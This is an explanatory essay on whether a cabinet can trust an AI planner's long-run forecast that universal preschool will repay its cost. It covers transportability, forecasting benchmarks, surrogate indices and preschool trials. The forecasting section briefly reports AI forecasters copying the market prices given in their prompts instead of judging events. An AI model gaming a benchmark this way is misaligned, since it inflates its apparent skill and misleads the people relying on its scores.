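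These are first-order approximations, and they become less accurate when errors are as large as 30%. If all five estimates are 30% too high, the planner's answer is 3.7 times the true gain. If all are 30% too low, it is about a sixth of the true gain.

The errors here probably move together, because the planner may have taken several of the numbers from the same few preschool programmes, or may overestimate the benefits of education in general. Measuring the first two factors perfectly would reduce the typical error from 67% to 52% if the errors are independent, and from 150% to 90% if they move together.

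### Using a link measured somewhere else

Researchers will have measured most links in another place or period. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when a causal effect found by experiment in one population applies to another where nobody can run the experiment, a property they call *transportability*.

Their simplest example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. If age is the only relevant difference, the trial's result for each age group can be reweighted by New York's age distribution:

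P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

Here P(y | do(x), z) is the chance of outcome y among people in group z when the experimenter sets their treatment to x in the trial. The star marks the new population.

Suppose a preschool trial raises scores by 0.30 standard deviations among poor children and by 0.05 among others. If 70% of the children in the trial are poor, the average gain is 0.225, which is above the 0.2 threshold for link 2. If only 20% of the country's four-year-olds are poor, the formula gives a national gain of 0.10, and the link fails even though the trial was sound, because poor children made up a larger share of the trial than of the country.

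The formula assumes that a poor child in the trial gains as much as a poor child elsewhere. Pearl and Bareinboim show such assumptions in a causal graph by adding a square for each suspected difference between the populations, with an arrow to whatever it affects. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that the two populations are alike in that respect.

The data may not show where the arrows belong. In another of their examples, researchers have recorded language skill but not age. Language skill varies with age but has no effect on the outcome. The same records could mean only that New Yorkers learn language earlier, in which case the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, or that they differ in age, in which case it may need adjusting.

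Sometimes no formula can combine the trial's results with the new country's records to give the effect there. Suppose schools in the new country may turn the same preschool place into a different gain, for reasons nobody has measured. The trial then measured a process that may not match the new country's, and the country's own records can't replace it if unmeasured traits of parents influence both which children attend and how well they do. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure for deciding whether a formula exists, given any causal graph that marks where the two countries may differ. When it finds none, the effect can't be estimated without further assumptions.

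Link 6 is a case of this kind, because universal preschool may change how employers set wages. It is also harder than Pearl and Bareinboim's problem, because their method uses observations from the new population. For link 6, that population is the workforce of the 2050s, which can't be observed yet, so the planner would have to forecast even the group shares in the formula.

### A chain that governments already use

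Climate economists build chains like this one in their *integrated assessment models*, which link greenhouse gas emissions to temperature, temperature to lost GDP, and lost GDP to a value in today's money. The US government has used three of these models to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

The step from temperature to lost GDP is the damage function. In DICE, a model by the economist William Nordhaus, GDP at a warming of T degrees is its level without warming multiplied by

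L(T) = 1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²).

Pindyck (2015) argues in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* that neither theory nor data support this curve or the values of π₁ and π₂. Studies of past weather cover small changes over short periods, so they can't show what decades at five degrees of warming would do. Pindyck notes that replacing T² with T³ would give very different losses. For example, with π₁ = 0, a squared and a cubed curve can both give a loss of 2% of GDP at two degrees of warming. Evidence from mild warming would fit both, but at five degrees the squared curve gives a loss of 11% and the cubed curve 24%.

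Pindyck also reports the modellers' answers that every model simplifies, that probability distributions can represent the uncertainty, and that experts who reject models still rely on unstated models. He replies that nobody knows the right distributions either, so running thousands of simulations with invented ones adds no knowledge. He would rely on expert opinion, perhaps with simple, transparent models.

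Pindyck is right about the simulations, but his alternative doesn't supply the missing evidence. The modellers also make a good point about unstated models, since Pindyck could attack the damage function only because Nordhaus had written it down. A preschool planner should likewise publish its curve for how quickly the pay advantage shrinks as more people finish school. The results of small trials would fit almost any such curve, because the trials barely change the number who finish.

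### From individuals to the whole society

Several of the preschool links concern individual children, while the recommendation concerns a country. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) tested whether models that predict individuals accurately also predict the group accurately. He studied societies of language-model agents that repeatedly agreed or disagreed with a statement while influencing one another. Using 9,455 published runs with 32 agents each, he fitted small statistical models to predict each agent's next opinion. He then let these models generate eight rounds on their own and compared their average opinion with that of the original agents.

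Knowing the opinions of an agent's neighbours improved individual predictions in all 16 settings, which covered four language models, two kinds of question and two tests on new material. It also improved group forecasts on new questions on average. When the network of relationships changed as well, the main analysis no longer showed a clear group gain. In one setting, with agents running on Llama, the two measures moved in opposite directions:

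| What the statistical model knew about other agents | Error for individuals (log loss) | Error for the group's average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| The average opinion | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| The average and the neighbours' opinions | 0.145 | 0.531 |

Itkin chose to highlight this setting after seeing the results, so it shows that a reversal can happen, but not how often it does. His agents were language models, and he doesn't claim they behave like human societies.

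A planner that predicts individual careers well could still be wrong about a national labour market. Itkin shows that the error in a group average is at most R√(D/2), where R is the range of possible values and D is the sum of the errors in predicting every agent in every round, plus a term for agents who move together. Good individual predictions therefore limit the group error, but the limit loosens as agents and rounds are added. For example, average opinion runs from −1 to +1, so R is 2. With an error of only 0.01 per prediction, 32 agents and eight rounds, D is at least 2.56 and the limit is about 2.3. Since no error could exceed 2, the limit guarantees nothing in this case.

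### Whether the graph is complete

Multiplying the seven links together assumes that nothing important is missing, and checking the links one at a time cannot test that assumption. Surveys and small trials could confirm individual links without revealing an omitted effect, such as primary schools losing teachers to the new preschools.

The planner's 80% for link 7 has to account for everything that could prevent repayment even if the first six links hold, including causes nobody has thought of. Confirming the first six links provides no evidence for that figure. The cabinet should therefore ask how the planner arrived at it, and what it would be if the planner had overlooked one effect as large as the teacher shortage.

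Existing data can expose some omissions. A graph with no arrow between two things often implies that they should be unrelated once other factors are held fixed, and records may show otherwise. But the available records come from a country without universal preschool, so they can't include effects that depend on it.

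## Accuracy on short-run forecasts as evidence about long-run ones

The cabinet has only the planner's judgement for link 6, on how employers will set wages in the 2050s, but it can test that judgement on other questions. Officials could ask the planner for the probabilities of several hundred events that might happen within a year, such as unemployment passing 5% by March, and score the answers as the dates arrive. The argument is that if the planner beats the best human forecasters, the cabinet should also trust its forecasts that nobody can score yet.

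### Scoring a forecaster

The usual measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. For *N* yes-or-no questions,

BS = (1/*N*) · Σ (*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Anyone can score 0.25 by saying 50% every time.

Suppose three out of ten events happen. A forecaster who gives all ten a 30% chance gets a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A rival gives 60% to five events, three of which happen, and 0% to the other five, none of which do. The rival scores 0.12. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the rival can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

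Scores also depend heavily on the questions. If two in a hundred of the events happen, a forecaster who says 0% every time scores 0.02 without knowing anything. A planner's score therefore means little without the scores of people or simple rules on equally hard questions for comparison.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

By mid-2026 the best AI systems were roughly as accurate as the best people on short-run questions. The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, a rolling test that gives equal weight to "dataset" questions, drawn from published series such as share prices, and "market" questions, drawn from platforms where people bet or vote on real events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.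 Tests of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results mean the data can't rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing it.

On 5 September, an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The Hindustan Times reported that other AIs came second and fifth, and that the winning bot's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such wins to exhibition results, although its writer works with an AI forecasting company.

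Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. In Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four professionals still finished above every bot.

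Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that ForecastBench's human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. They normally work in teams, which do better. The institute adjusts statistically for the two-year gap but admits that the adjustment grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The Metaculus results partly answer Good Judgment's objection, because the professionals and the bots competed in the same season.

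The company's complaint about the questions matters more for a planner. Answering some "market" questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, is closer to looking up statistics than to judging an unfamiliar situation. Some AI systems have also copied the market prices in their prompts. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's market scores, finds that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they were given and that none demonstrably beat it. There is no market price for preschool's effect on earnings in the 2050s, so a planner whose accuracy came from such prices would have nothing to copy.

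These contests also cover short periods. The Metaculus Cup has a four-month horizon, and all the questions Metaculus scored in the spring comparison resolved between January and May. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the resolved ones are mostly those with the shortest horizons.

### From months to decades

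Forecasting tools return a probability for any date, and a forecast for 2100 looks just like one for next month. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes a livestream in which he and Metaculus's director of product asked its new Autocast tool whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100.

One way to judge a long-run forecast is to measure how fast accuracy falls as the horizon grows, and extend the curve. Let skill be 1 − BS/BS₀, where BS is the forecaster's Brier score and BS₀ is the score of a simple rule, such as always stating how often similar events have happened. Suppose a planner's skill is 0.5 one month ahead and 0.25 a year ahead. At least two curves fit both measurements, and they give different results for 26 years ahead. If skill halves with every 11 extra months, practically none is left by then. If it halves each time the horizon grows twelvefold,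 the planner still has a skill of 0.10, which could be worth having.

Evidence from real forecasts is mixed. Chaos in the atmosphere makes weather forecasts random about 15 days ahead, so an excellent record on tomorrow's rain is no evidence of accuracy about rain next month. But the Hindustan Times also cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

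Evidence over decades is rare. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides some. It scores 25-year forecasts that had not yet come due when Philip Tetlock published in 2005, the last of which came due in 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change through force, negotiation or secession. The table gives average Brier scores over all three horizons.

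| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Error added by each extra year of horizon | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Specialists did better than others on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy fell two and a half times as fast. This suggests that where knowledge helps over five years, forecasts may also hold up better over 25, which is modest support for the extrapolation assumption within a single field. However, it rests on one comparison between two fields, and Tetlock and colleagues had picked slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance.

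Five-year scores alone would also have been a poor guide to who understood nuclear weapons. Only one of the 42 nuclear questions had resolved as yes within five years, so a rule that always predicted no change would have scored about 0.02, the same as the specialists. After 25 years, five had resolved as yes, the rule's score had worsened to 0.12, and the specialists beat it by a wide margin. In a slow-moving field, a short test can miss both real knowledge and the lack of it.

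Beyond 25 years, the scores stopped being useful for a different reason, which was that the more and less accurate forecasters gave nearly the same probabilities. The 1997 group also gave probabilities of nuclear war. Nuclear specialists gave lower probabilities than the others for the next 10 and 25 years, and they scored better because no war occurred. For the next 100 years, the specialists' average was 40% and the others' was 42%. The specialists' lead was also fragile, since a single nuclear war before 2007 would have put them behind.

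The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a larger project, ran into a similar problem. It asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about threats to humanity, some about the next few years and some about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that have resolved. Participants' accuracy on those 38 was almost uncorrelated with how much risk they predicted by 2100.

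The tournament leaves open whether short-run skill carries over to long-run forecasts, because nobody can measure accuracy about 2100 yet. If accurate forecasters' estimates clustered near the truth and other people's scattered evenly on both sides of it, the two groups' averages would match and the correlation would be zero even though skill carried over. The measurement was also crude. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and with 169 people, chance alone can produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Still, a government could not have used the short-run scores to choose between the rival views of the long run.

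*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Short-run questions cannot distinguish between two theories that make the same short-run predictions.

Better models may not close the gap quickly. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a US survey of the same people, conducted six times between 1986 and 2019. The models received a person's earlier answers and had to predict their 2019 answers. The study found that more computing power rapidly improves most simulations of opinions and of behaviour in experiments, but improves these predictions more slowly. It tested only open models with at most 70 billion parameters and no forecasting tools, so the result doesn't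 show how well the best current systems would do. Still, preschool's benefits emerge over decades of people's lives, so this task resembles forecasting them more closely than predicting next month's share prices does.

### From what will happen to what a policy would change

A planner could accurately forecast average earnings in the 2050s by extending today's trend and still not know whether preschool affects them. The cabinet needs to know how much preschool changes earnings, and that effect may be far smaller than the changes that will happen anyway.

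Forecasts come closer to policy recommendations when they answer conditional questions, such as how likely young adults are to earn above a certain level in 2055 if the government opens free preschools. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author spoke to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reported in November 2026 that the institute had tried such questions on AI systems about a year earlier. The systems did significantly worse than on unconditional questions and seemed not to fully grasp the idea of a conditional. The researchers expect gradual improvement and think the systems are still behind top superforecasters. This account is second-hand and gives no figures, and the institute was still preparing a proper benchmark.

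A perfect answer to a conditional question can still be wrong about cause. Imagine that the economy is equally likely to be strong or weak. A government opens preschools with a probability of 80% if the economy is strong and 20% if it is weak. High earnings follow a strong economy 70% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time, and preschool has no effect at all. Then:

P(high earnings | preschools open) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%

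P(high earnings | preschools don't open) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38%

Both forecasts are correct, but a minister who reads the 24-point gap as the benefit of preschool is completely wrong. Scoring won't reveal the mistake, because only the forecast for the option the government chooses ever resolves, and a forecaster who keeps giving such answers will look well calibrated.

The institute's researchers suggest building causal forecasts out of many conditional ones. In the example, the planner would give separate forecasts for a strong and a weak economy. The gap would disappear because, within each economy, high earnings are equally likely with or without preschool. Ten such yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, too many for a person but manageable for an AI system. The method works only if the list includes everything that influences both the decision and the outcome, and no one can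 confirm that from the forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company tries something similar, but that there is no known study of how well it works.

To study this, researchers need a world they can rerun, so the institute is using Freeciv, a free clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. An experimenter can save a game, change one decision, and play on many times with and without the change. The difference in average results is the true causal effect, so researchers can score an AI system's prediction of it. They can then compare the system's plain, conditional and causal forecasts in the same game.

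Applying Freeciv results to countries requires another extrapolation assumption, that the drop in accuracy from plain to causal questions will be similar in both, even if games are easier to predict. This is doubtful because Freeciv's rules are fixed and written down, whereas the planner has to work out from incomplete records how employers react to a better-schooled generation. If an AI failed in Freeciv, the cabinet would have good reason to distrust its causal claims, but success would be much weaker evidence for trusting them.

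### When the past stops being a guide

Much short-run forecasting skill consists of finding out how often something has happened before and adjusting a little. In the persuasion tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or slow trends that continued.

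AI has been the main exception. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests, and subject experts gave 24.6%. One result was gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

Perhaps this was a single mistake that showed up four times. If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. If all four depended on the general pace of AI, the ratio could be as low as about 4 to 1. On that view, the superforecasters were unlucky once and may do better next time. But Astral Codex Ten reports that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI's progress every year. It mentions another possible explanation, which is that starting from historical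 frequencies works almost everywhere else but works badly for AI. In green technology, though, both groups in the tournament overestimated progress. Superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

For preschool, the main risk is in links 5 and 6. The planner estimates the value of schooling from past labour markets. If AI changes which skills employers pay for, the planner could keep forecasting next quarter's unemployment very accurately until shortly before its estimates for the 2050s became useless.

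### Choosing test questions from the same field

Risk analysts have a formal method for judging experts' answers to questions that can't be checked, using their answers to questions that can. In mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model, experts answer the client's questions along with seed questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

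With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should on average have one true answer below the low value, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high value. The calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much as the expert did. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62. An expert with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, whose ranges are far too narrow, scores about 0.0001. The expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

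Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, checked whether these weights help on new questions. In each of 33 studies they set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. The weighted combination beat a plain average of the experts in 26 studies. If weighting made no difference, a result that good would occur about one time in a thousand. On the questions used to set the weights, it won in 32 studies, so part of its apparent advantage did not carry over to new questions.

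This is good evidence that accuracy carries over from some seed questions to others in the same field, but it is not direct evidence about the client's own questions. Analysts can rarely check the answers to those, so Colson and Cooke had to use seed questions for the test as well.

The cabinet can still learn from Cooke how to choose its questions. It could ask the planner to predict the results of finished but unpublished preschool trials. These questions are causal, concern the right subject and resolve within months. Language models show some promise on such questions. Ziems and colleagues cite earlier research in which models forecast average treatment effects for a wide range of social science studies. The results must be new to the planner, because a model that has already read them gains a false advantage, as it can in tests on history. Even a perfect score on small trials would not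 test link 6.

### Relying on the best judge available

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the future of advanced AI, makes the optimistic case. He observes that society still settles its most important questions by subjective judgement, which gives leaders wide discretion. Better tests and better ways of examining models' internal workings might one day show which AI systems have superhuman judgement and give reliably honest advice. People could then accept those systems' best guesses on many questions they now dispute, and publicly ignoring such advice would come to look like misconduct.

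Human advisers have no track record of predicting policy effects over thirty years either. If the planner beats the finance ministry's economists on every question that can be checked, the cabinet would need a special reason to prefer the economists on thirty-year questions, which nobody can check. Habit may be the only reason it trusts the planner less.

But the best judge available may still not be accurate enough to act on. The best meteorologist can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next month, so a farmer does better to plan for both. Shulman's main example is also of limited help with long-run forecasts. He imagines AI advisers during the COVID-19 pandemic recommending an early halt to travel out of Wuhan and much more spending on vaccines. Governments would have seen many of the consequences within months and could have used them to judge whether the advisers deserved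 trust, but they couldn't judge advice about preschool this way until the 2050s.

The argument also assumes that systems with good short-run records will agree about the long run. Suppose two planners have equally good records, but one expects most of the pay advantage from schooling to survive link 6 and the other expects it to disappear. The cabinet can't use their records to choose between them, and if it has consulted only one planner, it won't know about the disagreement.

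## Early outcomes as predictors of late effects

When two planners with equally good records disagree about a policy's effects in the 2050s, the cabinet can look at its early effects. For example, children who win a preschool place in a lottery this autumn will take a school-entry test within about a year. If they outscore the children who lost, and if higher scores lead to higher pay, the test results are already evidence about earnings at 30.

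A *surrogate outcome* is an early measurement used to predict a later outcome that nobody can observe yet. Cancer researchers use tumour size this way because survival takes longer to measure. Using a surrogate to judge a new policy assumes that early and late outcomes will be related under that policy as they were in the past.

A surrogate needs more than a correlation with the late outcome. The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Once researchers know the surrogate, knowing who received the treatment should tell them nothing more about the late outcome:

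P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Here Y is the late outcome, S is the surrogate, and W is 1 for treated people and 0 for untreated ones. Suppose two groups of children have the same entry scores, but only one group went to preschool. Under Prentice's criterion, both groups should have the same average earnings at age 30. If the preschool group earns more, preschool helped those children in some way the test did not measure.

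Prentice called his criterion "rather restrictive", and a single test score is unlikely to meet it. Preschool may also teach children to concentrate and get along with others, and employers may pay for both.

### Combining early measures into an index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) makes the criterion easier to meet by combining many early measures. The method needs a new experiment, in which the late outcome is still unknown, and older data on people whose late outcome is known. The older data don't have to record who received the treatment. For preschool, a government could use the school and tax records of people now in their thirties.

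1. Choose early measures S, such as test scores and attendance, and background characteristics X, such as parental income, that appear in both datasets.
2. In the older data, estimate the average late outcome for people with each combination of S and X. This average, μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], is the *surrogate index*.
3. Use μ to give everyone in the new experiment a predicted late outcome.
4. Subtract the average prediction for the untreated group from the average for the treated group.

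The result equals the true long-run effect under three assumptions. Below, ⊥ means "is independent of", and G is E for people in the experiment and O for people in the older data.

- Unconfoundedness: among people in the experiment with the same background, treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. A lottery ensures this. W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X, G = E
- Surrogacy: the early measures capture everything that the treatment reveals about the late outcome, which is Prentice's criterion with background characteristics added. W ⊥ Y | S, X, G = E
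- Comparability: people with the same early measures and background have the same late outcomes on average in both datasets, and the same spread around that average. G ⊥ Y | S, X

Athey and colleagues prove that the two datasets can't refute these assumptions. To test them, a government has to wait for some late outcomes or find an older experiment where those outcomes are already known.

### Tests against known results

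Athey and colleagues used such an experiment. It tested Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, the trial assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

The researchers set this result aside and tried to recover it from Riverside's early data. They built the index from 13,725 people at three other California sites, without using data on who had been treated there. The table compares the index with a simpler method that assumes the average effect so far will continue.

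| Quarters of early data | Effect predicted by the index | Effect if the early average continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 | 4.2 points | 10.4 points |
| 6 | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
| 12 | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |

With six quarters of data, the index's estimate was within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. The simpler method's estimate was nearly twice the true effect because the programme's benefits shrank over time.

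However, this test was easier than predicting earnings from preschool scores, because the first six quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year average and the early measures included employment itself. With only the first quarter's data, the index would have missed most of the effect.

The researchers then used the late outcomes to check the assumptions. Surrogacy looked reasonable from about the fifth quarter. Comparability failed, because employment over the nine years was about 1.1 percentage points lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same background and the same outcomes in the first six quarters. The estimate may still have been accurate because a gap that affects everyone in Riverside equally cancels out when treated people there are compared with untreated ones, though a gap that varied with people's early outcomes would not.

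Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data would have been consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. Most of the index's apparent precision therefore comes from the assumption. Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of indices that have matched long-run results, for reuse in later evaluations. Such a library could fill up within a decade or two for job training, but checking a preschool index that predicts earnings at 30 takes 26 years each time.

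Results elsewhere are mixed. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested the index on business revenue, and after the first month the index's estimates were indistinguishable from the actual 18-month effect. In nine long-run randomised trials in development economics, the method's estimates tended to be too low, which would happen if the early measures missed some of the ways the programmes helped.

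### From entry scores to earnings

Suppose a trial finds that preschool raises school-entry scores by 0.2 standard deviations. In older records, a score one standard deviation higher goes with 10% higher earnings at 30. The predicted gain in earnings is 0.2 × 10%, or 2%.

Children of well-educated parents tend to score higher at age five and would probably earn more whatever their scores. If causes like this explain half of the 10% difference in pay associated with one standard deviation in scores, raising a child's score by that amount raises pay by only 5%, and the predicted gain from preschool falls from 2% to 1%. If preschool needs a gain of 1.5% to repay its cost, it no longer appears worth funding after this correction.

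Analysts can adjust for parental education if the records include it, but not for unrecorded influences. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that such influences can bias the index even when the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measures. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to cases with unobserved confounding, which no method can handle without further assumptions.

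Preschool may also affect pay in ways that have nothing to do with the score. Let *b* be the true percentage gain in pay from one standard deviation of score, and *d* the percentage change that comes by other routes. Then:

effect on earnings = 0.2 × *b* + *d*

With *b* at 5%, the 0.2 gain in entry scores adds 1% to earnings. If preschool also makes children more persistent and *d* is 3%, the total gain is 4%. If large classes leave children with less self-control and *d* is −3%, earnings fall by 2%. The entry scores are identical in both cases. To be sure that preschool raises earnings at all, the cabinet would have to rule out a loss of 1% or more through these other routes. A larger trial would measure the 0.2 more precisely but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about *d*.

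Link 6, on whether wages hold when whole cohorts gain, also makes comparability difficult. If employers care mainly about rank, raising every child's score by 0.2 would change nobody's pay, even though older records would still show that higher scorers earn more.

### The surrogate paradox

In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better late outcome, yet the treatment makes the late outcome worse. The best-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which reported its main results in 1989 and 1991.

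People who had frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these heartbeats, so doctors prescribed them hoping to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's irregular heartbeats, then randomly assigned patients to keep taking the drug or switch to a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

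The irregular heartbeats were a warning sign, and the drugs did suppress them, but the drugs also harmed the heart in ways that the surrogate didn't measure. In terms of the preschool equation, *d* was negative and outweighed any benefit from steadier heartbeats. Studying more patients, or measuring their heartbeats better, would only have made doctors more confident in the wrong answer. The harm became clear only when researchers counted deaths in a randomised trial.

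### How often the sign reverses

CAST shows that the paradox can happen but doesn't measure how common it is. Online platforms have the most experience with this question, because they constantly use short experiments to decide about long-run results. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report what 26 experimenters from 15 platforms and four universities concluded at a one-day workshop. Their standard problem was to predict, from a week of clicks, likes and return visits, how a change to a ranking algorithm would affect the number of daily users after six months.

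Most participants thought changes rarely help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. Microsoft's researchers looked for an experiment whose result was significant in one direction and later significant in the other, but found none. In 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

The Netflix figure is weaker evidence than it appears. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that roughly four-fifths of the two-month results showed no significant effect, so a rule never to launch anything would have agreed with at least that many decisions. When the surrogate index favoured a launch, the two-month result agreed 79% of the time. The index favoured only 65% of the changes that the two-month results favoured.

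The known cases in which an early effect later reversed are mostly in a few areas, including pricing, aggressive charging in games and the quality of content. Facebook once weakened its filters against clickbait and other low-quality material for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than other users, but after two years they were less active. A preschool that drills children for the entry test could produce a similar pattern.

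The surrogate index learns the connection between early and late outcomes from older records, which can bias its estimates. In a 21-month experiment, the music service Pandora varied how many advertisements listeners heard, so researchers could compare the true long-run effect with estimates from ordinary usage data. The estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with detailed statistical controls. Sigerson and colleagues also warn that an index's confidence interval covers only sampling error, so it can be narrow even when the estimate is badly biased.

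The participants preferred to learn the connection between early and late outcomes from past experiments, but an index learned that way needs at least as many long experiments as it has components. Few platforms have that many. An index of ten early measures for preschool would need at least ten long-run preschool trials, ideally of similar programmes. Participants generally found that an index works only for experiments of the same kind and can go out of date as the experiments change.

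Surrogates are much easier to validate for websites than for social policy. The largest platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year and can leave a few running for a year to see whether their surrogates worked. The early and late outcomes are often the same measure taken at different times, such as visits this week and visits in six months, whereas a test score at age five and a salary at 30 have little in common. Most website changes also don't affect the rest of the user's life, but universal preschool changes what primary teachers can expect of their pupils and, later, whom employers can hire. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that, even with the advantages websites have, nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment.

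### Preschool in Tennessee and Boston

Two studies followed children after lotteries decided who got a place in large public preschool programmes in the United States. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) studied 79 Tennessee sites that had more applicants than places. *The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston* (Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters, 2021) used the random numbers that broke ties between applicants to the city's public preschools.

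| | Tennessee | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Children compared | 2,990, all from low-income families | 4,215, with no income limit |
| Year of entry | 2009 and 2010 | 1997 to 2003 |
| Later test scores | Lower in maths and science in third grade, and in every subject tested in sixth | No detectable effect from third to tenth grade |
| Behaviour | More disciplinary infractions | Fewer suspensions and less juvenile incarceration |
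| Latest result | Sixth grade, at about age 12 | On-time college enrolment up 8 points, from 46% |

In a subgroup of 1,076 children in the Tennessee study whose parents had agreed to extra testing, those who attended preschool were clearly ahead at the end of the year, especially in literacy. Most of that lead had gone by the end of kindergarten. By sixth grade, 11.7% of the children who had attended preschool were receiving special education, compared with 8.4% of those who had not. Some of that gap may exist because schools had an extra year to identify the needs of children who attended, but this doesn't explain why those children also had lower test scores.

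The programme met nine of ten widely used quality standards, so poor quality is not an obvious explanation either. Durkin and colleagues suggest that preschool taught skills that can be fully mastered, such as the letters of the alphabet, which other children soon learned in kindergarten. They also suggest that classes of 20 four-year-olds need so much control by adults that children may not learn to control themselves. Neither explanation has been tested in this trial.

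The effect of preschool also depended on later schooling. About 12% of the Tennessee children went on to better schools with better teachers, and in that group the children who had attended preschool were ahead in third grade. The same score at entry can therefore be followed by different results, which is a problem for any index that gives that score a fixed value.

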